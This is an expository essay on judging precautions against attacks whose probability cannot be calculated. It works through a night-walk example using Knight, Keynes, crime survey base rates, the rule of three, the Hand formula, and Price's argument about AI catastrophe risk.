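# Precautions against a possible attack whose probability cannot be calculated

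## The question and the terms it needs

People often have to decide whether to guard against an attack without knowing how likely it is. A shopkeeper may have to decide whether to buy window shutters, and a hospital how much to spend on keeping hackers out. Both face a threat, which here means a harm that another agent might cause, whether or not anyone can say how likely it is. Both can buy a precaution, a costly step taken before the harm that makes it less likely or less severe. If they knew the probability of an attack, they could weigh it against the price. Usually they do not, and economists, statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what a sensible person should do in that case.

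### A walk home at night

Suppose a person is walking home at night with a stranger walking behind them. A taxi would cost $20. Assume for now that it would remove the danger completely. Suppose also that an attack would be as bad for the walker as losing $200,000, counting injury, fear and lost earnings. Nobody can calculate the chance that the stranger will attack. Should the walker take the taxi?

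With a probability in hand, the standard method is to work out the expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability:

expected loss of walking = probability of attack × $200,000

If the chance of attack is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $200, ten times the fare. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 20 cents and the taxi looks like a waste. The expected loss is an average over a great many walks; on any one night, the walker loses either nothing or the equivalent of $200,000. At one in 1,000, a million walks would result in about 1,000 attacks and $200 million of harm, while a million taxis would cost $20 million. At one in a million, the same number of walks would result in about one attack, and the taxis would cost a hundred times as much as the harm they prevented.

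Most people would call both of these chances small, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the walker needs to know more than that an attack is "unlikely".

Past cases are the obvious place to look for a better answer. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from, and a base rate is how often the event happened in that class. Suppose a district had 12 street attacks after dark last year, in the course of three million walks. The base rate is one in 250,000, and the expected loss is 80 cents. Suppose also that six of those attacks happened on unlit streets after midnight, where people made only 30,000 walks. In that narrower class, the base rate is one in 5,000 and the expected loss is $40. The same records can therefore justify either walking on or calling the taxi, depending on which past walks count as similar to this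 one.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It can differ from the base rate, which describes past cases. The walker may know the base rate for the district and still have a much higher credence in an attack, because the stranger has just crossed the road at the same moment as the walker for the second time.

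### Measurable risk and uncertainty

In 1921 two economists argued, in separate books, that some chances cannot be measured. One of them, Frank Knight, sorted probabilities in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die from the die itself, without throwing it. The chance that a building will burn down has to come from records of fires. Neither method works well for a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The decision is too unlike other decisions for past results to help much, so the manufacturer relies on an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

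Knight proposed "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. The difference mattered to him because a business can get rid of risk by grouping cases. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but a fairly constant share of them do, so the breakages become an ordinary cost like glass or labour. Insurance does the same for fires by pooling many buildings. This method is much less useful when nobody can assemble a group of similar cases. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can name the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. The walker is in roughly that position, able to name the outcomes (an attack or no attack) but not their probabilities.

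In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes disputed the popular view that every probability can be measured. He treated a probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, based on how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If a thunderstorm breaks out during a walk, the walker is less likely to reach home alive, but the evidence may not determine how much less likely. Some probabilities cannot even be ranked as higher or lower than others. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes thought, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not.

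On this account, the walker's probability has no hidden numerical value. If the police later supplied good statistics, the walker would have a new probability based on new evidence, rather than learning the value of the old one. Keynes kept to the broad view for the rest of his career. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

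The walker still has to decide whether to call the taxi, and the opposing view holds that this choice can reveal a probability. If the walker would pay a fare of at most $200 to be rid of the danger, and cares only about expected loss, then he or she is acting as if the chance of attack were one in 1,000. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) defended treating probability as personal in this way, and called personal probability "a good key, and the best yet known". On this view, people who have no base rate still have credences they can reason with.

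Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, would quote a price for practically any risk. Keynes pointed out that such a price shows only that the underwriter thinks the premium exceeds the risk, so it does not follow that every risk can be given a number. In August 1912 the quoted rates for insuring against the election of each of three American presidential candidates were 60, 30 and 20 per cent. These add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was sure of a profit and needed no opinion about who would win. Similarly, someone who pays $20 for a taxi to avoid a dangerous walk shows only that avoiding the danger seemed worth at least $20.

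Knight conceded that a person who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and must bet on the colour of the next one, has to act in practice as if the chances were equal. More generally, he wrote that when a person treats a single case in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act, and that people express their estimate as a fraction and feel towards it as they would towards any other odds.

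Both sides can agree that the walker may end up acting on something that looks like a probability, but they disagree about how much weight that number deserves. Consider two walkers on the same street with the same stranger behind them. One has a credence of one in 1,000 and takes the taxi, and the other has a credence of one in a million and walks on. They may both be consistent, so we cannot use consistency alone to determine which of them has judged the street correctly. Nor can a credence that we have inferred from a person's choice serve as the reason for that choice. The personal view is right that people still have to decide when they lack statistics, but Knight and Keynes are also right that putting a figure on a guess adds no evidence to it.

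### Why a probability may be incalculable

"Nobody can calculate the chance" may describe several different situations. Four matter here, and more than one can apply to the same threat.

**The necessary records do not exist.** Police forces count attacks, but nobody counts the strangers who walked behind someone for ten minutes and then went into their own homes. Without that second count, nobody can work out what share of such strangers attack. For a new kind of threat, there may be no attacks to count either. Sometimes the solution is to start counting, but the data will come too late to help someone walking home tonight.

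**Records of attacks exist, but they fit individual cases badly.** Knight repeats a statistician's warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, whose death rate was lower than that of the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population includes groups of every age and condition, with very different death rates, and the soldiers did not resemble it. A city's overall rate of street attacks is a poor guide to the risk for a person alone on an unlit road at one in the morning for the same reason. Narrowing the class of cases improves the fit but leaves fewer of them, until the class contains only tonight's walk and has no base rate. One can always widen the class "if the bars are let down", as Knight put it, but the cases then become less relevant to the one in question.

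**Experts disagree about the model.** Two criminologists may accept the same records and still calculate different probabilities of an attack. One thinks the place matters most, because attacks cluster on a few corners, while the other thinks the hour matters most, because attacks follow the closing time of the bars. For a quiet street at closing time, the first calculates a low probability and the second a high one. The walker cannot calculate which model to trust, and averaging the two figures would assume that both deserve equal trust.

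**An adversary chooses.** Unlike the roll of a die, an attack depends on what the attacker wants and what he thinks he can get away with. English judges faced a milder form of this difficulty in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). A newspaper had run a beauty competition in which one man was to pick 12 winners from 50 finalists, and a finalist sued because she had lost her opportunity to be considered. The defence argued that her chance could not be calculated because it depended on his personal taste. The Court of Appeal let her damages stand, and one judge reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 people made the average chance about one in four. He also accepted that some losses depend so completely on another person's free choice that no one can assess them. An attacker's choice is harder to assess than a contest judge's, because the attacker may take the precaution itself into account. If everyone on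 one street starts to take taxis, a robber can move to the next street, and last year's records would then be a poor guide to where robberies will happen.

These differences affect what the walker should do next. More data would help with missing records, and closer matching would help with a poor fit. Neither will necessarily resolve a conflict between models, and an adversary can make good data outdated.

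### Two easy answers

When people cannot calculate the probability of an attack, they are tempted either to ignore the danger or to assume the worst. Both responses rest on a definite claim about the probability, although they can sound like modest responses to ignorance. People who ignore the danger reason that nobody can say how likely an attack is, so there is no reason to spend $20 on guarding against it. Those who assume the worst think the walker should behave as if an attack were going to happen, because nobody can rule it out.

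Someone who ignores the danger because it is unknown is treating its probability, and therefore the expected loss, as zero. That is about the strongest claim anyone could make about the stranger, and much stronger than "very unlikely", since even a one-in-a-million chance leaves an expected loss of 20 cents. The walker doesn't know how often such strangers attack, but that is no evidence that they never do. The walker may still have good reasons to refuse the taxi, such as a judgment that attacks on this street are extremely rare, but the decision then rests on that judgment, which other people can question.

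Treating the attack as certain sets its probability at one and the expected loss at $200,000, so a taxi would be worth taking at $100,000 as well as at $20. This assumes that every such stranger attacks, which is false, because people often walk home behind someone without attacking them. It also gives poor guidance once we stop assuming that the taxi is safe, since the driver is a stranger too and nobody can rule out an attack by the driver. If whatever we cannot rule out counts as certain, both ways home end in an attack and the walker has no reason to prefer either. More careful rules take account of the worst case without treating it as certain. One of them is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

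Keynes thought that in practice people take the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, and mostly ignore changes "about the actual character of which we know nothing". He also thought that this calm has little basis and can suddenly turn to fear. He was writing about investors, but a walker might similarly pay no attention to strangers for years, then hear about one attack and take taxis for a month, even if the street has become no more dangerous.

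Avoiding both mistakes takes several steps. The walker can first ask what the evidence supports, even if it doesn't yield a number, and then how likely an attack would have to be for the taxi to be worth $20. A rough answer to the first question is often enough to decide. When it isn't, the walker needs a rule for choosing that doesn't depend on a single probability, a way to avoid being frightened into paying for protection against every imaginable danger, and a way to account for attackers who adapt and strangers who mean no harm. The same steps apply to artificial intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander have argued over what follows from not knowing the chance of an AI catastrophe, and developers have to decide what to do about dangers they can't rule out.

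## What can be inferred when no probability can be calculated

The best evidence on how often strangers attack people comes from national surveys, in which interviewers ask a large sample of people what crimes they have suffered. Police records miss the many crimes that victims never report. In the United States, victims reported to the police only about half of the violence that strangers committed in 2024, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the annual survey report of the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

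Tapp and Coen put the rate of violence by strangers in 2024 at 10.8 crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, up from 7.1 in 2020. This covers rape and sexual assault, robbery, and other assaults, including threats and failed attempts. It leaves out murder because the survey relies on interviews with victims. The Bureau's newest figures, published in October 2026 in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), put violence of all kinds at 25.7 crimes per 1,000 people in 2025. They do not separate strangers from other offenders, so the 2024 rate is the latest one the walker can use.

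The Office for National Statistics estimates from its survey for the year ending June 2026 that strangers had been violent towards about 0.7% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. That is 7 per 1,000, close to the American figure, but the American rate counts crimes and the British one counts victims. A person whom strangers attack three times is therefore counted three times in the first and once in the second. The difference can be large. Across all violence in the United States in 2024, there were 23.3 crimes per 1,000 people and 14.5 victims.

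### From a yearly rate to a single walk

None of these figures is a chance per walk. To get one from the American rate, the walker needs several assumptions.

The estimate starts from 10.8 crimes per 1,000 people a year. In data running to 2010, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about half of violence by strangers happened while the victims were travelling, shopping or enjoying themselves away from home. If that still holds, 5.4 crimes per 1,000 people remain. The Bureau also found that 47% of violent incidents in 2005 took place between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. That share covers all violence, but if it also holds for violence by strangers, about 2.5 crimes per 1,000 people remain. The estimate then assumes that all of these happened to people on foot, and none in bars or on trains, which certainly overstates the number of crimes against walkers. It also assumes that an average person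 takes 200 walks a year after dark.

chance per walk = 2.5 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 200 = about 1 in 80,000

The last assumption is the least supported, and it strongly affects the estimate. With 50 walks a year instead of 200, the chance per walk would be one in 20,000.

The result also depends on what counts as an attack. The walker in the example fears something as bad as losing $200,000, and a shouted threat is far less bad. In the same data to 2010, about 22% of the victims of violence by strangers were injured. If the walker counts only attacks that injure someone, the chance falls to about one in 360,000.

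### Which past cases to count

The figure of one in 80,000 is for an average person on an average night walk. The survey also gives rates for narrower groups, but only for all violence combined. The estimates in the table therefore depend on two assumptions, that violence by strangers varies between groups in the same proportion as all violence does, and that everyone makes 200 walks.

| Reference class | Violent crimes per 1,000 people, 2024 | Rough chance per night walk |
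|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 12 or older | 23.3 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 34.8 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Aged 65 or older | 7.5 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Living in a city | 34.0 | 1 in 55,000 |
| Living in a rural area | 16.7 | 1 in 110,000 |

Men and women suffer violence at similar rates overall (24.7 and 21.9 per 1,000), but in 2005 strangers made up 54% of the offenders who attacked males and 34% of those who attacked females. If those shares still hold, the chance of violence by a stranger on a given walk is about one in 65,000 for a man and one in 120,000 for a woman.

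The survey counts crimes per person, not per walk, so it doesn't show that a night walk is safest for the old. People who stay in after dark cannot be victims on the street. If people over 65 make 30 night walks a year instead of 200, their risk per walk is about one in 37,500 rather than one in 250,000, which is worse than the figure for the young. Comparing night with day also requires counting walks. Violence splits almost evenly between the two, but if people make nine-tenths of their walks by day, each night walk carries about eight times the risk of a daytime one.

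Readers noticed a related mistake in Schneier's *What to Worry About* (2008), a blog post that passed on the advice to worry less about strangers and more about people one knows. The post compared the total murders committed by strangers with the total committed by relatives and acquaintances. One reader objected that these totals are a poor guide to the danger from one particular stranger, because people meet so many strangers without incident. Another pointed out that people take precautions against strangers, who may therefore be more dangerous than the statistics suggest. The walker's risk may likewise be higher than the survey rate, which already reflects all the people who took a taxi.

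There is also the stranger behind. The walker wants the chance of an attack on walks where somebody is following, and neither survey measures that. Still, it is possible to put a limit on it:

chance of attack with a stranger behind = chance of attack × share of attacks that begin with a stranger behind ÷ share of walks with a stranger behind

The probability that a stranger is walking behind, given that an attack occurs, can't exceed one. So if a stranger walks behind on one night walk in ten, a stranger's presence multiplies the average chance of attack by at most ten, from about one in 80,000 to about one in 8,000. The walker could check the one-in-ten figure by keeping count for a few weeks.

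Tonight's walk belongs to several of these classes at once, and philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. Each rate may be accurate for its class, but counting more attacks will not settle which class the walker should use. The usual advice is to take the narrowest class with enough cases. How many are enough is a matter of judgment, and rates become unstable sooner than one might expect as the class narrows. Among Americans who had separated from a spouse, the rate of violence rose from 43.1 per 1,000 in 2023 to 74.7 in 2024, but Tapp and Coen found no statistically significant change. In a sample with few such people, a jump of that size can be due to chance. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, warns that the 2024 survey's small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions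 even about national trends.

Even for a single class, the base rate depends on how interviewers ask. In 2024 the Bureau tested a new questionnaire on half of its sample. The old one gave 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people and the new one gave 28.7. In England and Wales, the official figures cap how many repeated offences one victim can add. Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds* (2026) reports research finding that this cap hides up to 39% of violence against women and 26% of violence against men.

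These difficulties could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two, five or ten, but the walker began with no idea whether the chance was nearer to one in 100 or one in a billion, and the surveys make both implausible. The probability of a threat with no past cases is much harder to estimate, which is one reason people disagree so widely about which reference class suits an AI catastrophe.

### What a run of safe walks shows

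Most people who walk home at night have never looked at a crime survey. They judge the risk from having walked the same way many times without being attacked.

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what such a record shows, called the rule of three. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same number, p, on every walk, and that each walk is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one walk safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n walks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The rule looks for the value of p at which such a lucky run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

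(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p = about 3/n

For a thousand safe walks, this upper bound is 3 in 1,000, or about one in 333. If the true chance of an attack were any higher, the chance of a thousand safe walks would have been below 5%. This is far weaker reassurance than most people would expect. At one in 333, the expected loss from walking would be $600 a night. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, where the expected loss equals the $20 taxi fare, the walker would need about 30,000 safe walks, or 150 years at 200 a year.

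The 5% is a convention, and a person who wanted to be surer could use 1%, which changes the 3 to 4.6. The two assumptions matter more than this choice. A thousand walks before the streetlights failed provide little evidence of how dangerous the street is in the dark. If a robber moved into the area last week, only the walks since then count as trials of the danger he poses.

The rule gives a ceiling and no estimate. The true chance could lie anywhere below one in 333, including at one in a billion. A much older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, does give an estimate. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at

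(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After a thousand safe walks, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an attack on the next walk at 1 in 1,002, about a third of the upper limit from the rule of three. This more precise figure depends on the assumption that, before the first walk, every probability of attack between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The rule then averages over the probabilities that remain plausible after the safe walks. In effect, it adds two imaginary walks to the record, one safe and one ending in an attack.

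A person who has never walked home before has a record of 0 attacks in 0 walks, so the rule gives a one in two chance of attack on the first night. Treating all values of p as equally plausible also means being 99.9% sure, before looking at any evidence, that more than one walk in 1,000 ends in an attack, which few people who have lived in a city would believe. A walker who accepts the survey estimate could instead start from 80,000 imaginary walks with one attack among them. A thousand safe walks would then lower the estimate only from one in 80,000 to one in 81,000. The same thousand walks can therefore support an estimate of about one in 1,000 or one in 81,000, depending on what the walker believed at the start.

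### Treating possibilities as equally likely

Laplace's starting point is a case of the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. If the walker has no evidence about whether the stranger will attack, applying the principle directly to the two possibilities, attack and no attack, seems to give each a probability of one in two.

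If every outcome on a list is treated as equally likely, the probability of an attack depends on how the outcomes are listed. A stranger walking behind someone might attack, overtake, turn off into a side street, go into a house, or stop to make a phone call, which makes the chance of an attack one in five. A more anxious walker on the same street might list robbery, assault and no attack, and get two in three.

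Treating all rates of attack as equally plausible, instead of all possibilities, does not avoid the problem, because a rate can be written in more than one way. One person might write it as p, the chance of an attack on each walk, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of an attack is then one in two, as in Laplace's rule. Another might write it as one attack in every N walks and treat every N from one to a million as equally plausible. The average chance is then about one in 70,000. Both people claim to know nothing about the rate, but their answers differ by a factor of 35,000.

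The principle works well when something in the situation makes the possibilities alike, such as the identical shape of a die's six faces. In *Chaplin v. Hicks*, the beauty contest had fixed numbers of finalists and prizes. Someone walking down a street at night has no such list of possibilities, so dividing the chances equally depends on how the walker words them. A one-in-two chance of attack also conflicts with evidence that almost everybody has. Most adults have had strangers walk behind them many times, and far fewer than half of those strangers attacked.

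### When the calculation may be wrong

In some cases, experts do calculate a probability, and it comes out extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the probability of the disaster if the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

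where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. An expert report supplies P(X | A). The second half of the sum, which covers the possibility that the report is mistaken, is missing from it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total chance of disaster is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

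One in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Very able scientists also make errors when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one of the ingredients.

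Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The classic reply relies on a safe record, like the walker's thousand safe walks but much longer. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any accelerator can produce, and both are still there.

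Physicists had used an argument of this kind for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, and calculated that the chance of a disaster from strange matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, Ord and colleagues point out, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the physicists had calculated. A gap did turn up after the machine had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the survival of the Earth is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody on a planet that had been destroyed would be around to look at the record. (The walker's thousand safe walks have the same weakness in a milder form, since a person whom a robber had killed would not be counting.)

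The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous, each meant to apply if the one before it failed. According to several physical theories, the black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they could be dangerous at the collider but harmless when produced by cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they could not. If they did lose their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

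Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought it still did not cover enough. If the Earth were destroyed, at least 6.5 billion people would die, so to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000, the total probability must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

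Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error will nearly always raise the estimate when the stated risk is one in a billion. A mistake could also make the true risk smaller than the stated one, but there is almost no room below one in a billion. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. They accept that their own argument may be flawed, but calculate that even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of that should raise an estimate of one in a billion about a hundredfold in their main example.

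The weak point in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. The invented illustration above used one in 10,000. Their own example uses one in 1,000, with the same one-in-a-billion estimate and the same rate of error, and the result is just over one in a million, about ten times the illustration's. Many flaws in an argument also don't make its conclusion false. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument about accelerators, their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the limit physicists had calculated before anyone found the gap. Ord and colleagues' argument gives good grounds for distrusting one in a billion as a final answer, but much weaker grounds for any particular number in its place.

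The walker can also apply the formula to the survey estimate. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the figure of one in 80,000 rests on a bad assumption, for example about the number of walks, and that the chance of attack is one in 5,000 if so. The total is then one in 32,000, more than double the original estimate. The correction matters much more when the original estimate is one in a billion, because it then makes up almost all of the total.

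### A range in place of a number

The walker therefore has many possible probabilities and no good reason to pick one. The evidence usually supports a probability range rather than a single number. A probability range is a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude.

Safe walks can lower the upper end of the range of plausible probabilities, but they can't raise the lower end above zero, because even a thousand safe walks are what one would expect if no stranger ever attacked. Only actual attacks can raise it. Strangers have attacked walkers, so the lower end of the walker's range is above zero, while the range for an accelerator destroying the Earth, which has never happened, extends down to almost zero.

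In the walker's district, the recorded rate was one attack in 250,000 walks after dark, and one in 5,000 walks on unlit streets after midnight. Most of the estimates from the national survey fall between these two rates, including the one that takes into account a stranger behind the walker. One in 250,000 to one in 5,000 is therefore a reasonable range for tonight, although the limits are rough and another careful person might set them somewhat differently. Over that range, the expected loss from walking is between 80 cents and $40, while the taxi costs $20.

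Averaging the two estimates does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged. The average of the two chances is about one in 9,800, which makes the expected loss $20.40, slightly more than the fare, so the walker would take the taxi. If the walker instead averages 5,000 and 250,000 walks per attack, the result is 127,500 walks per attack and an expected loss of $1.57, which favors going on foot.

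## How likely an attack must be before a precaution pays

The walker can work out how likely an attack would have to be for the taxi to be worth $20, and then ask whether the real chance is higher or lower than that. This uses the range without averaging it or picking a single best estimate.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss from an attack, and p the probability of an attack if nobody takes the precaution. Let r be the share of the danger that the precaution removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The precaution then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, and it is worth its cost when

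p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost:

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

For the taxi, C is $20 and L is $200,000. If the taxi removes all the danger, p* is 20 ÷ 200,000, or one in 10,000. If it removes only 80% of it, perhaps because the walker has to wait on the street for the taxi, p* rises to one in 8,000.

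The walker can calculate the threshold, p*, without crime records. The walker knows the fare exactly and can only guess roughly at the loss and the share of danger removed, but an error in either guess changes p* only in proportion. If an attack were as bad as losing $400,000, p* would be one in 20,000.

A threshold of one in 10,000 per night is easier to picture as a yearly figure. Over 250 nights the taxi costs $5,000, so it is worth taking only if the yearly chance of a serious attack exceeds $5,000 ÷ $200,000, or one in 40. At that rate, if 40 colleagues walked home the same way every working night, one of them would be seriously attacked each year on average. Most people have some idea whether their own street is that dangerous, even if they cannot tell whether the chance on a given night is nearer to one in 5,000 or one in 50,000.

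Cheap precautions have much lower thresholds. Suppose that crossing the road costs the walker five cents' worth of time and removes a quarter of the danger. Its break-even probability is one in a million, far below the range of one in 250,000 to one in 5,000 that the evidence supports, so the walker should cross. Each precaution makes the next one harder to justify. After the walker crosses, the taxi can remove only the other three-quarters of the original danger, so the taxi's break-even probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 7,500.

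### The Hand formula

American courts have used the same comparison to decide whether someone was careless. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled on a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly while moving other barges, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept the barge afloat. But the bargee, its caretaker, had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak.

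The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury that would result (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Dividing both sides by L gives P > B/L, which is the break-even test for a precaution that removes all the danger.

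Hand put no figures into his formula, but used it to explain why there could be no general rule about absent bargees. The danger is greater when a storm threatens or a harbour is crowded, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and a man who lives aboard has to go ashore at times. The bargee had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse, in a busy wartime harbour where hurried men were likely to make mistakes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and did not decide what care he owed at night.

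The formula leaves out r, but the court took account of it in dividing the damages. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest from a bargee, so his presence would not have stopped the barge from breaking away. The owner therefore recovered the collision damage in full. However, a bargee could have called for help once the barge was leaking, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

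### Why many false alarms can be the right policy

Someone who follows the break-even rule will have many false alarms, meaning precautions taken against a threat that was not there. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, used this to explain why the defences that people and animals evolved, such as panic and vomiting, so often seem excessive. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when nothing is burning because a missed fire would be far worse.

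Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, so when a noise only just justifies running, 99 out of 100 flights will be unnecessary. Nesse's earlier *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* used 300 and 300,000 kilocalories, which makes 999 out of 1,000 flights unnecessary. He recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his calculations. These proportions apply only to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower.

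The same holds for taxis. If the chance of attack is one in 10,000, then 10,000 taxi rides cost $200,000 and prevent, on average, one attack that would have done $200,000 of harm. The policy breaks even, although about 9,999 of the rides will look like a waste of money afterwards. A long run of uneventful rides therefore doesn't show whether the walker was right to take them, because rides taken against a one-in-a-billion danger would have been just as uneventful.

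Nesse's rule treats each decision on its own. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that must repeatedly choose between feeding and fleeing. It uses up one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it needs ten units to breed. In this model, the animal should flee less readily when predators are common, because fleeing only postpones the meal to a period that is just as dangerous and leaves the animal hungrier. When predators are rare, it can run from faint noises and eat later. If fleeing uses up no energy, the animal should flee more readily when predators are common, as one would expect.

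Someone who takes the same walk 250 times a year but can afford only 30 taxis may be in a similar position. On a fairly safe street, 30 rides may cover every night when the chance of attack is above one in 10,000. If the street becomes more dangerous and 100 nights are above that level, the walker has to save the taxis for the 30 most dangerous and walk on some nights that would previously have justified a ride.

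### "Big bang, low bar"

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) offered his title as a slogan for the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He thought the principle needed a slogan because even well-qualified people forget it, whereas every scientist can recite that correlation is not causation.

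His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it would be too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected, one asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the managers then overruled their engineers.

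According to Price, NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of disaster of one in 100,000. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay costs $1 million and halves the danger, and that losing the shuttle and its crew is as bad as losing $4 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above one in 2,000. Management's figure is far below this threshold, so it would justify launching without the delay. At the engineers' figure, the delay prevents an expected loss of $20 million, twenty times its cost. NASA would not have needed to know whether the chance was one in 50 or one in 200, because both are well above the threshold.

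Price concludes that the side whose mistake would be worse has to meet the higher standard of proof. He takes the idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack cases so as to miss very few real ones. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In the *Challenger* case, the side that wanted to launch should have had to meet the higher standard. Price was writing about artificial intelligence, in response to an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of an AI catastrophe as fearmongering. He argued that anyone who wants to set such a danger aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who raise it have to show much less.

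One objection is that engineers, unlike people worried about AI, can base their probabilities on evidence. Price replies that this is a difference of degree. Nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either, and when people can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough expert judgments.

Price's principle is sound but incomplete, because it mentions only one of the three quantities that set the threshold. If a loss is a thousand times larger and the precaution also costs a thousand times more, the break-even probability stays the same. Price writes mainly about taking a risk seriously, which may require only some research and attention, so a very low probability is enough to justify it. Halting an industry would cost vastly more and would therefore require a much higher probability. Supporters of a very expensive precaution also have a good deal to prove. A low threshold does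 not show that the probability of any particular danger exceeds it.

### Child abduction by strangers

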